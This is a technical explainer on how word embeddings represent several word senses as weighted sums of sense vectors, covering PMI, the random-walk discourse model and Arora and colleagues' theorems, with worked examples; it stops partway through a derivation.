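# Word embeddings as weighted sums of word-sense vectors

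## Word vectors and words with several meanings

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically 300 of them, that represents a word. A computer learns the list from a large collection of text (a corpus), using only the words that occur near that word. Words with similar neighbours get similar lists, so a program can calculate how similar two words are in meaning. Search, machine translation and text classification used these vectors in the 2010s, and large language models still begin by turning each piece of input text into a vector.

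The standard methods of that period gave each word one vector, although many words have several meanings. *Tie* can refer to an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, and all three meanings share a single list of numbers. Sanjeev Arora, Yuanzhi Li, Yingyu Liang, Tengyu Ma and Andrej Risteski, computer scientists at Princeton University, studied this shared list in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They concluded that it is approximately a weighted sum of the lists the meanings would have if each were a separate word.

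### Counting neighbours

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *delicious*, words that also appear near *spinach* and *chard*, can guess that it names a leafy green vegetable.

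To do something similar with a corpus, a program takes each word in turn, looks at a window of, say, four words on either side, and counts every pair of central word and neighbour. The raw counts mislead, because *the* turns up next to nearly everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

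PMI(w, x) = log( p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x)) )

Here p(w, x) is the share of all pairs that have w at the centre and x as the neighbour, p(w) is the share that have w at the centre, and p(x) is the share that have x as the neighbour. If the two words occurred independently, p(w, x) would equal p(w) times p(x), so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm would be 0.

Suppose an invented corpus has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have *tie* at the centre. *Shirt* is the neighbour in 200 of the 10,000, or 2 percent, so we would expect it next to *tie* twice by chance. If the actual count is 20, the ratio of actual to expected is 10 and the PMI is the natural log of 10, about 2.30. Using another base only rescales the numbers. The same calculation for three more neighbours gives the rest of the table.

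| Neighbour of *tie* | Pairs with this neighbour | Expected next to *tie* | Counted next to *tie* | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shirt | 200 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 2.30 |
| goalless | 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2.08 |
| the | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| enzyme | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

*The* drops to zero despite appearing ten times, and *goalless* scores almost as high as *shirt* with only four appearances. A neighbour that never appears next to *tie* would have a ratio of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity, so practitioners commonly replace such values, and often all negative ones, with 0. Negative values are also unreliable. Jurafsky and Martin's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* points out that two words that each make up a millionth of a text would occur together by chance only once in a trillion pairs, so it takes an enormous corpus to show that they occur together less often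 than that.

*Shirt* and *goalless* both stand out in the row for *tie*, though hardly any single use of *tie* would appear near both. The row therefore combines the clothing and football senses before any vector is trained.

### Inner products, cosines and weighted sums

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. It is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places. It also grows with the lengths of the vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. In tables of counts, frequent words have longer vectors.

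Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product of two vectors by both their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using Wikipedia counts, in which each word's vector records how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near it. The vectors are (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*. The cosine between *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and between *cherry* and *information* it is 0.018.

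A linear combination, or weighted sum, multiplies each of several vectors by a number and adds the results, as in 0.5 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 3) = (3, 6). All the combinations of two vectors that point in different directions form a plane, which is the subspace the two vectors span. Three vectors generally span a three-dimensional subspace, and so on. The inner product of a weighted sum with another vector is the same weighted sum of the individual inner products. For example, if v = 0.5a + 2b, then v · c = 0.5(a · c) + 2(b · c) for any vector c.

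In a vocabulary of 60,000 words, the size Arora and colleagues used, each word has a row of 60,000 PMI values computed from the counts. To turn these values into an embedding, one can look for 300-number vectors, one per word, whose inner products match them with the smallest total squared error. The fit is rough, with an error that Ma put at 17 percent in slides for a talk on the work.

The two best-known methods are less direct. Word2vec, a software package by Mikolov and colleagues, learns its vectors by training a model to distinguish a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced this technique, called negative sampling. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits the inner product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count,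 with less weight on rare pairs.

Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that the guessing task also fits vectors to PMI values. Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. If the vectors have enough dimensions, word2vec does best when the inner product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector equals the PMI of the two words minus log k, where k is the number of random words per real neighbour. With only a few hundred dimensions the match is approximate, and training penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones.

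### One vector for every meaning of *tie*

Linguists call a word with more than one sense polysemous. Strictly, the term applies only when the senses are related, and words that share only a spelling, like the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money, are homonyms. Arora and colleagues use "polysemous" for both kinds. They treat *tie* as a single token standing for several unrelated words, a view they describe as simplistic but instructive. It is simplistic because the garment is related to the act of tying.

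Arora and colleagues define a sense of a word as a distinct distribution of neighbouring words. *Tie* occurs near *trousers* and *blouse* when it means the garment, and near *scoreline* and *goalless* when it means a drawn match. This definition does not always agree with a dictionary. *Paint* has different neighbours in painting a wall and painting a mural, so the definition treats these as separate senses, though Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are controversial. Senses also depend on the corpus, because a meaning that never occurs in the training text cannot affect the vectors.

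Around 2015, many researchers thought a single vector was unsuited to representing a word with several meanings. Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2015), in *SENSEMBED*, wrote that word embeddings are "by their very nature unable to capture polysemy", because training merges the evidence about different meanings into one representation. The 2016 version of the Princeton paper quoted this remark as typical of the general view. The usual remedy was a multi-prototype embedding, which stores a separate vector for each sense of a word.

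Nobody disputed that a word's vector merges its meanings. Whether merging destroys the separate meanings depends on how training combines them. If training adds the vectors for each meaning in a regular way, someone who knows what those vectors look like may be able to recover them from the sum.

### Sense vectors and the Linearity Assertion

Describing how the meanings combine requires a vector for each meaning. Arora and colleagues define these vectors through a thought experiment. It starts with an ordinary embedding, in which *tie* has one vector, v_tie. Someone then goes through the corpus by hand and replaces every occurrence of *tie* with a new token for its meaning there: *tie1* for the garment, *tie2* for the drawn match, and *tie3* for the physical act. Training the new tokens with the same method, while keeping the vectors of all other words fixed, gives the sense vectors v_tie1,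 v_tie2 and v_tie3.

Holding the vectors for all other words fixed puts v_tie and its sense vectors in the same coordinates. This matters because training only constrains inner products, which do not change when all the vectors are rotated together. Two separate training runs can therefore produce equally good embeddings whose vectors point in quite different directions, so adding a vector from one to a vector from the other would be meaningless.

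The experiment remains a thought experiment because labelling senses by hand takes so much work. Iacobacci and colleagues noted in 2015 that the largest corpus with hand-labelled senses, SemCor, was then more than two decades old. They instead used a program to label a Wikipedia dump of about three billion tokens. It assigned a sense with high confidence to just over half of the content words, and word2vec then learned a vector for each labelled sense. The vector for the river *bank* landed near *upstream* and *downstream*, and the one for the financial *bank* landed near *savings bank* and *trust company*. So vectors for individual senses can be learned. But because these vectors were trained from scratch, the results do not show how a sense vector relates to the single vector word2vec learns for a word when its senses are not labelled.

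The Princeton group's claim about that relation, which they named the Linearity Assertion, is

v_tie ≈ α1 v_tie1 + α2 v_tie2 + α3 v_tie3 + …

where the weights α1, α2, α3 are numbers that are zero or positive. The claim is a demanding one, because the right-hand side contains only a handful of vectors. With 300 vectors in general position one can build any point in a 300-dimensional space, and the equation would hold trivially. With three, the combinations fill a thin slice: a vector picked at random has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest point in a subspace that three others span. If v_tie lies close to the span of its sense vectors, that calls for an explanation.

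The equation does not fix the weights, and Arora and colleagues changed their account of them between versions of their paper. The equation also isn't enough to find the senses from v_tie alone, since a given vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. To narrow the choice, they require all words to share about 2,000 directions, which they call discourse atoms.

Arora and colleagues first posted *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* on 14 January 2016. They revised it that July and three times in July 2018, and posted the final version on 7 December 2018. It was published in volume 6 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, dated 2018. In the July 2016 abstract, they wrote that sparse coding, the technique that finds the atoms, can recover the senses. In the final abstract, they wrote more carefully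 that it recovers vectors that "approximately capture" the senses.

### Why a simple sum was unexpected

Researchers knew before 2016 that word vectors have linear structure. The difference between the vectors for *woman* and *man* is close to the difference between those for *queen* and *king*, so a program can solve analogies by subtraction. Mikolov and colleagues had also noticed that adding two word vectors often gives a meaningful result. Arora and colleagues name the analogies as their inspiration. But these are relations between different words, and it is less clear why the vector for one word should be a weighted sum of vectors for its several meanings.

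The obstacle is the logarithm in PMI. Suppose *tie* has only two senses, with half of its 100 pairs in the invented corpus coming from the garment and half from the drawn match, and that *shirt* occurs 19 times with the garment and once with the match. The count expected by chance is one for each sense, so the ratios are 19 and 1. The ratio for the undivided word is 10, exactly the average of the two. The calculation is linear up to this point, but PMI then takes the logarithm of each ratio, which gives 2.94 for the garment, 0 for the match and 2.30 for the undivided word. That last value is well above the average of the two senses, 1.47.

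Different weights might help. Inner products are linear and approximate PMI, so the Linearity Assertion implies that one set of weights should work, roughly, for every neighbour of *tie*. For *shirt*, the garment's weight would have to be 2.30/2.94, or 0.78. A more weakly associated neighbour might occur next to the garment three times as often as chance predicts and next to the match exactly as often as chance predicts. Its ratio with *tie* as a whole would then be 2, and the garment's weight would have to be log 2/log 3, or 0.63. No single weight fits both neighbours exactly. After listing the formulas behind word2vec, GloVe and PMI in slides, Ma writes that the logarithm "seems to exclude linear algebra".

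The training procedure adds to the difficulty. Word2vec starts from random vectors and improves them in many small steps. The error it reduces is nonconvex, so the process can settle in more than one place, and there is no formula for the end point. Arora and colleagues write that one would expect theoretical results about the inner structure of such vectors to be hopeless. However, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), the same five authors had already proposed a simple probabilistic model of how text is generated, and had proved that under this model inner products match PMI up to a scale factor and a small error. They used a variant of that model to explain the sum.

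## Why a word's vector is a linear function of its average context

The average context of *tie* is a vector computed by averaging the vectors of the few words around each occurrence, then averaging the results over all occurrences. In 2018 Arora and colleagues proved that, under an idealized model of how text is generated, multiplying any word's average context by the same matrix gives approximately that word's vector. The Linearity Assertion follows because the average context of *tie* is a weighted average of the average contexts of its senses.

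### A drifting topic that emits words

The idealized account of text goes back to the group's 2015 paper on PMI. Under another title for that paper, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, describe a hidden vector c, the discourse vector, which stands for what the text is about at a given point. It has as many entries as a word vector, and it determines how likely each word is to come next:

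p(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

The partition function Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v_x) over every word x in the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential makes words much more likely to appear if their vectors point the same way as c. If the inner product of c with the vector for *shirt* is 3 higher than with the vector for *enzyme*, *shirt* is about 20 times as likely to appear.

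After each word the discourse vector takes a small random step, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. The first version of the paper, *Random Walks on Context Spaces* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015), gives the example of a gender coordinate that makes words like *he*, *king* and *man* more likely when it is positive, and *she*, *queen* and *woman* more likely when it is negative. The topic can also jump occasionally, since this affects too few pairs of neighbouring words to matter.

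The calculation depends on assumptions about how the vectors are distributed. The discourse vector always has length 1 and, in the long run, points in all directions equally often. The word vectors are isotropic, so they have no preferred direction either. Formally, each is a random vector with independent Gaussian entries, multiplied by a random positive number with a fixed upper limit. That number gives the word vectors different lengths, which is necessary because, in the model, a longer vector makes a word more frequent.

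Isotropy implies that Z_c is nearly the same for almost every c. Turning c towards one group of words raises their terms in the sum and lowers others, but the total hardly changes because tens of thousands of vectors point in all directions. We therefore don't have to recompute Z_c over the whole vocabulary for each topic, which is the usual obstacle to working with such models.

### Why inner products match PMI

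The topic barely changes between two adjacent words w and w′, so the probability of the pair is roughly the average of exp(c · v_w) exp(c · v_w′) / Z² over all discourse vectors c, where Z is the near-constant value of Z_c. The product of exponentials equals exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)).

In d dimensions, the inner product of a fixed vector u with a random vector of length 1 is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance ‖u‖²/d, where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The average of exp(X) for such a Gaussian X is exp(variance/2). Taking logarithms gives

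log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

To get the PMI, subtract the logarithms for the two single words from the logarithm for the pair. The log Z terms cancel. Since ‖v_w + v_w′‖² equals ‖v_w‖² + ‖v_w′‖² + 2 v_w · v_w′, the squared lengths cancel too, which leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

In this model, the logarithm in PMI undoes the exponential in the rule for emitting words, which allows a simple linear structure that the logarithm had seemed to rule out. For pairs anywhere within a window of q words, the formula gains a constant, log(q(q − 1)/2), comparable to the shift of log k that Levy and Goldberg found in word2vec.

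The approximation is more accurate for the probability of a word pair than for its PMI. Two unrelated words have nearly perpendicular vectors, so their predicted PMI is close to zero and the error can be as large as the PMI itself. On Wikipedia, Arora and colleagues measured an average error of 5 percent when they used squared lengths to fit the logarithms of pair counts, compared with the 17 percent mentioned earlier for PMI.

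They also tested the assumptions on vectors for 68,430 words, trained on about 3 billion tokens. For 1,000 random discourse vectors, Z_c mostly stayed within 10 percent of its mean. The second formula above predicts a linear relationship between the squared length of a word's vector and the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the two had a correlation of 0.75. These vectors were trained to fit the model's own formula, which makes agreement easier to obtain, but Z_c was also nearly constant for vectors from GloVe and from one variant of word2vec.

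### Estimating the topic from one word and from a whole window

The 2015 model implies that a word's vector is proportional to its average context, with no matrix relating the two. Real embeddings do not behave that way, so in 2018 Arora and colleagues changed the distribution of topics. Their new model draws the topic vector c from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the topic varies in each direction. It then uses c to draw each of the n words in a window independently, by the same exponential rule.

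Because c can now have any length, Z_c cannot stay constant. The authors assume that it grows as Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z. Everything else follows from a fact about Gaussians: if a probability density is proportional to exp(b · c − ½ cᵀPc), for a vector b and a suitable matrix P, then its mean is P⁻¹b. (The notation cᵀPc means the inner product of c with Pc.)

Suppose first that we see a single word w and want to estimate the topic. By Bayes' rule, the probability of c given w is proportional to the probability of w given c, times the prior probability of c. The word contributes exp(v_w · c − ‖c‖²), and the prior contributes exp(−½ cᵀΣ⁻¹c). Multiplying them gives a density with b = v_w and P = Σ⁻¹ + 2I, where I is the identity matrix, so

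E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

If we see the whole window instead, there are n word factors rather than one. Their vectors add up in b, and their −‖c‖² terms add up in P:

E[c | w₁, …, wₙ] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ)

The law of total expectation connects the two estimates. If we know only that a window contains w, our estimate of its topic must equal the average of the estimates we would make after reading each such window in full. Therefore

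(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ E[v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ | w]

Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ + 2I, and writing the sum as n times the average, gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

v_w ≈ A · E[(v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ)/n | w], with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

The matrix A depends on the window size and on how topics vary, but not on the word. The vectors v_w in the theorem are the model's hidden parameters. Under this model, GloVe and word2vec produce (Σ⁻¹ + 4I)^(−1/2) v_w, which is a fixed linear transformation of v_w, so the theorem also applies to their vectors.

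### What the matrix does to common words

In coordinates where Σ is diagonal, A is diagonal too. A direction along which the topic has variance λ gets the entry

(n + 2nλ) / (1 + 2nλ)

For a window of 20 words and λ = 1, this is 60/41, or about 1.5. For λ = 0.01 it is 20.4/1.4, or about 14.6.

| Variance λ of the topic along a direction | Entry of A for n = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 14.6 |
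| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.05 |

Every entry is at least 1, but only the relative sizes of the entries affect a vector's direction. A vector's component along a direction where λ = 1 shrinks to a tenth of its former size relative to the component along a direction where λ = 0.01.

The top row shows why the entries can be as large as n. The window in the theorem includes w itself. If the topic never varies along some direction, the other 19 words give no information about w in that direction, and their contributions average out to zero. This leaves only w's own component divided by 20, so multiplying by 20 restores it.

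The directions with large λ correspond to common topics and therefore to common words. The windows around any word w contain many words like *the* and *with*, which shift the average contexts of all words in the same direction. A shrinks this shared component. When Arora and colleagues estimated A from real text, the direction it shrank most had *with*, *as* and *the* among its nearest words.

### Giving frequent words less weight

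The exponential rule is a poor account of words like *the*, which turn up whatever the topic is. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, dealt with this by adding terms to the 2015 model that let a word occur out of context. The version used in the work on word senses is

p(w | c) = α p(w) + (1 − α) exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

With probability α, the next word is drawn according to its overall frequency p(w), and the topic plays no part. A frequent word is then weak evidence about c, because it would probably have appeared anyway. To find the most likely c for a window, the authors approximate the logarithm of each word's probability by a linear function of c near c = 0. The solution points along a weighted sum of the word vectors, in which each word has the weight

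a / (a + p(w)), where a = (1 − α)/(αZ)

This weighting is called smooth inverse frequency (SIF), and the weighted average is the SIF embedding of the text. With a = 0.001, a word that makes up 5 percent of the corpus gets a weight of 0.02, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99. The 2017 method for sentences also subtracts a direction that all the sentence vectors share.

Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2020), in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*, correctly object that the derivation is inconsistent. The linear approximation is accurate only near c = 0, yet the method then looks for the best c among vectors of length 1. They also argue that the best values of a, between 0.0001 and 0.001, force α so close to 1 that the model ignores context. This gets the inequality backwards. Z is at least the size of the vocabulary, so with 100,000 words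 and a of at least 0.0001, the definition of a makes α at most 1/11. Their experiments confirmed that SIF weighting beats a plain average on sentence similarity, even after subtracting the shared direction from both.

In their work on word senses, Arora and colleagues replaced the plain average in Theorem 1 with the SIF embedding of the window. The proof above does not strictly cover this, because the extra term makes the distribution of c given a word non-Gaussian. The substitution made little difference in their tests of the theory, but it improved the results when they used the method to find word senses.

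### Predicting the vectors of held-out words

Theorem 1 can be tested without knowing Σ. Arora and colleagues started from GloVe vectors and sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia. For every occurrence of a word w, they computed the SIF embedding of the 20-word window around it, and averaged these embeddings to get a vector u_w. They set aside a random third of the words and used linear regression on the rest to find the matrix A that minimizes the sum of ‖A u_w − v_w‖².

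If the theorem holds, the same matrix should also predict the vectors of the words left out of the regression. The average cosine between A u_w and the true vector v_w on those words was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without the matrix, the average cosine between u_w and v_w was about 0.58. Results were similar for word2vec vectors and for vectors trained on the 2015 model's objective.

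Overfitting can't explain the high cosine, because the matrix has only 90,000 entries, was fit to 12 million values (300 for each of 40,000 words), and was tested on different words. But the regression could have produced any matrix, so the high cosine shows that some linear map works, not that the map has the form n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

The theorem also solved a practical problem with older methods that find a word's senses by clustering its contexts. The words closest to a cluster's centre are often uninformative, even though one would expect the centre to represent a sense. The paper illustrates this with 1,000 random Wikipedia windows containing *access*, grouped into five clusters, and compares the four words nearest to a centre before and after multiplying by A.

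| Cluster of windows with *access* | Nearest words before | Nearest words after |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | and, provide, providing, a | providing, provide, opportunities, provision |
| Centre 2 | and, a, to, the | access, accessible, allowing, provide |

A cluster centre averages the contexts of some of a word's occurrences, so it has the same excess of common words as the average over all occurrences. Multiplying by A removes much of that excess.

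### The same matrix for words seen only once

If a matrix learned from frequent words converts contexts into vectors, it should also give a usable vector for a word with very few contexts. *A La Carte Embedding* (Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues, 2018) builds a method on this idea and cites Theorem 1 as its justification. Arora, Liang and Ma worked on both papers, so the second extends the first but is not an independent check of it. The method fits the matrix by regression on plain sums of context vectors, without SIF weights, and the paper reports average cosines of 0.9 or more between the matrix's outputs and the vectors used to fit it.

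One of their tests used 300 words, each with a definition. They excluded those words from the regression, computed a new vector for each from its definition alone, and checked where the word's original vector ranked among more than 250,000 candidates by closeness to the new vector.

| Method | Median rank of the original vector |
|---|---|
| Sum of the definition's word vectors | 3,381 |
| The same sum without very common words | 861 |
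| nonce2vec, a modified version of word2vec | 623 |
| À la carte (sum multiplied by the matrix) | 165.5 |

The matrix helped less when the goal was to match human judgments of similarity. For invented words, each shown in six example sentences, leaving out very common words gave a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, against 0.39 for à la carte. For rare words with many example sentences, retraining word2vec from scratch gave better vectors. Khodak and colleagues were also able to apply the method to phrases and dictionary senses, because the formula's only input is a list of contexts.

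### Which assumptions fit real text badly

The model assumes that words are independent of each other once the topic is fixed, so word order and grammar have no effect. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (Frandsen and Ge, 2019) gives the example of *complex number*, whose meaning is not *complex* plus *number*. The paper extends the 2015 model with a term for pairs of words linked by grammar. For *complex numbers*, adding the two word vectors gives neighbours like *function* and *integers*, while the extended model gives *eigenvalues*, *hermitian* and *quaternions*, along with a few unrelated words. The independence assumption matters less for average contexts, which discard word order anyway.

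Isotropy is harder to defend. If the word vectors had no preferred direction, the table of PMI values for all pairs of words would have d equal eigenvalues, so each of the d dimensions would account for the same amount of the table. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that the eigenvalues computed from Wikipedia are spread over a wide range. In their 2015 experiments, Arora and colleagues had already reported singular values with a quadratic mean of 34.3 and a minimum of 11, which they considered close enough. Eigenvalues are the squares of these, so the average eigenvalue was nearly ten times the smallest.

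Whether vectors look isotropic also depends on how words are weighted. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) notes that the usual measures treat all words as equally frequent, although a few words make up much of any text. Rescaling the vectors to be uniform in all directions worked considerably better when each word was weighted by its frequency.

Theorem 1 needs only the assumption that Z_c grows as Z exp(‖c‖²), and does not use isotropy directly. If the word vectors are isotropic and all have the same length, Z_c grows exponentially with ‖c‖², with a coefficient of 1 in suitable units. But word vectors must differ in length for words to differ in frequency, and then Z_c is a mixture of exponentials with different rates. The longest vectors dominate this mixture when c is long, so the assumption is least accurate for the most strongly marked topics.

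Vector length causes a further problem, because a longer vector makes a word more likely under every topic related to it. In *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, Ethayarajh (2018) constructs a case in which a sentence of two unrelated words is as probable, given its own estimated topic, as a sentence that repeats one word, only because the unrelated words have longer vectors. He replaces the inner product with the angle between the vectors and gets better results on sentence similarity.

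The matrix found by regression in the 2018 paper seems to correct for more than the variation in topics that the model describes, perhaps including the common words that the exponential rule fits poorly. Arora and colleagues report that (Σ⁻¹ + 4I)^(−1/2) is close to a multiple of the identity because Σ⁻¹ is small. If no eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹ exceeds 4, then every λ is at least 0.25, and for 20-word windows all the entries of A lie between 1 and 2.7. Such a matrix can turn a vector by at most 28 degrees, but raising the cosine from 0.58 to 0.94 takes a turn of about 35 degrees.

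### Recent theory without a hidden topic

Later work derives a similar linear relation in a different way. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's training objective with a polynomial approximation that performs almost as well. They found exact formulas for this version's entire training process and final vectors, which depend only on the corpus statistics and the training settings. The model learns one set of directions at a time until it has used all its dimensions. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the most important directions correspond to recognizable topics. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) also solves the training of a simple network exactly, but examines how a concept's directions become aligned across contexts.

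The final vectors come from a table M with one entry for each pair of words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write the entry as

M(w, x) = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = p(w, x)/(p(w) p(x))

When r is near 1, this is close to PMI, which is log r. In the invented corpus from the previous section, *shirt* has r = 10 next to *tie*, which gives an M of 1.64 and a PMI of 2.30. For a pair that never occurs together, M is −2 instead of minus infinity. Each coordinate of the word vectors is one of the table's leading eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value.

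Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict, for example, that the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, because how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They found the circle in word embeddings and inside large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

The formula also implies a version of Theorem 1. By definition, multiplying M by one of its eigenvectors gives the same eigenvector times its eigenvalue. Applied to every coordinate at once, this means

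v_w = Λ⁻¹ Σₓ M(w, x) v_x

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of leading eigenvalues and the sum runs over all words x in the vocabulary. A word's vector is again a fixed matrix times a weighted sum of other words' vectors. When r is near 1, M(w, x) is roughly r − 1, and r is the frequency of x near w divided by its frequency overall. The sum is then an average context in which each neighbour counts in inverse proportion to its frequency, minus a vector that is the same for every w. SIF weights do something similar for common words, and Λ⁻¹ shrinks the directions with the largest eigenvalues, much as A shrinks those of common topics.

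This argument does not depend on a discourse vector, a Gaussian distribution or isotropy, so it is less surprising that the regression worked so well on text that doesn't fit the model. The argument is only approximate for strongly associated neighbours like *shirt* and *tie*, because M never exceeds 2 however large r becomes.

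## How much each sense contributes to the vector

If a word's vector is an average of its contexts, the weight of each sense should equal its share of the word's occurrences. If the garment accounts for 70 percent of the occurrences of *tie*, it supplies 70 percent of the average context, so its weight should be 0.7. Arora and colleagues adopted this rule in 2018, as Theorem 2 of the final paper. In 2016 they had proposed a logarithmic rule, after an experiment in which the weight of a rarer sense fell only with the logarithm of its frequency. Under that rule, a sense ten times as rare as the main one still has half the main sense's weight.

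The choice between these rules matters most for rare senses. A sense that makes up a tenth of a word's uses is easy to detect in the vector under the 2016 rule, but under the 2018 rule it barely stands out from the chance similarities between unrelated words.

### Merging two words into one

Merging two words into an artificial ambiguous word (a pseudoword) avoids the hand labelling needed to split a real word into its senses, and the two "senses" already have vectors. In the 2016 experiment, Arora and colleagues picked two random words, w₁ and w₂, with w₁ the more frequent, and counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of a new token. They deleted the two words' vectors, v₁ and v₂, kept all other word vectors fixed, and trained a vector for the new token.

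The new vector lay close to the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂. Its cosine with the plane averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while a random vector in 300 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.08 with a given plane. At a cosine of 0.97, the part of the vector outside the plane is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

Within the plane, the weights depended on r, the frequency of w₁ divided by the frequency of w₂:

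v_new ≈ α v₁ + β v₂, with α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 1 − c log₁₀ r, where c ≈ 0.5

The more common word kept its full weight, while the rarer word's weight, β, fell by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the ratio of their frequencies. This formula can only hold up to a ratio of about 100, where β reaches zero. It also describes only a trend, since the logarithm of the ratio explained a little less than half of the variation in β across 100 merged words (correlation −0.67).

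### Logarithmic weights from fitting PMI

The 2016 explanation starts from an embedding method that fits inner products to PMI. With all other vectors fixed, training chooses the vector z for the new token w that minimizes

Σₓ p(x, w) (PMI(x, w) − v_x · z)²

where the sum runs over all neighbours x. Merging adds the frequencies of the two words, so p(w) is (1 + 1/r) times p(w₁) and (1 + r) times p(w₂).

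Consider a neighbour that occurs near w₁ but never near w₂. The merged token has the same number of co-occurrences with it as w₁ had, but the token itself is more frequent. The PMI therefore falls by log(1 + 1/r). For a neighbour that occurs only near w₂, it falls by log(1 + r):

PMI(x, w) = PMI(x, w₁) − log(1 + 1/r) for neighbours of w₁

PMI(x, w) = PMI(x, w₂) − log(1 + r) for neighbours of w₂

For r = 10, the losses are 0.10 and 2.40. The loss is the same for every neighbour of the rarer word, however strongly it was associated with that word.

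Arora and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions to turn these losses into weights:

- The original vectors fit PMI perfectly, so v_x · v₁ = PMI(x, w₁), and likewise for w₂.
- No neighbour occurs near both words. Most pairs of words never occur together, so two unrelated words should share few neighbours.
- The vector of each neighbour of w₁ is a multiple of v₁ plus random noise, and likewise for w₂. The first version of the paper also assumes that v₁ and v₂ are at right angles.

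If we write z as αv₁ + βv₂, the neighbours of w₁ then respond only to α, and those of w₂ only to β. The error for the neighbours of w₂ becomes

Σₓ p(x, w₂) ((1 − β) PMI(x, w₂) − log(1 + r))²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = 1 − c₂ log(1 + r), where c₂ = Σₓ p(x, w₂) PMI(x, w₂) / Σₓ p(x, w₂) PMI(x, w₂)²

The same steps give α = 1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r), which is close to 1 when r is large.

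In the simplest case, all neighbours of w₂ have the same PMI with it, m. Then c₂ is 1/m, and β is the fraction of the PMI that remains after the loss. The measured slope of 0.5 per factor of ten corresponds to c₂ ≈ 0.22 with natural logarithms, so m ≈ 4.6. Neighbours with this PMI occur next to the word about 100 times as often as they would by chance. Differences in c₂ between words also explain some of the scatter in the measured weights.

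Taken literally, the first two assumptions contradict each other. A neighbour that never occurs near w₂ has a PMI of minus infinity with w₂, which no inner product can equal. The second assumption also fails for *the*, which occurs near almost everything. This does little harm, because *the* has a PMI of about zero with both words and with the merged token, so it fits any choice of weights. Neighbours strongly associated with both words are a more serious problem, but random pairs of words should have few of them.

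The first version also argues that β should stay well above zero even for a word 100 times as rare as the other, because the loss is then less than 5. But with the measured slope, β reaches zero at a loss of 4.6.

### Frequency weights from averaging contexts

The derivation of Theorem 2 is shorter. Suppose a word w has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times in the corpus. If we collect many random windows containing w, a share f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of them will use the first sense, and the rest will use the second. The average context u_w is therefore a weighted average of the average contexts of the senses, u₁ and u₂:

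u_w = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · u₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · u₂

By Theorem 1, multiplying any token's average context by the matrix A gives approximately its vector. Multiplying both sides by A gives

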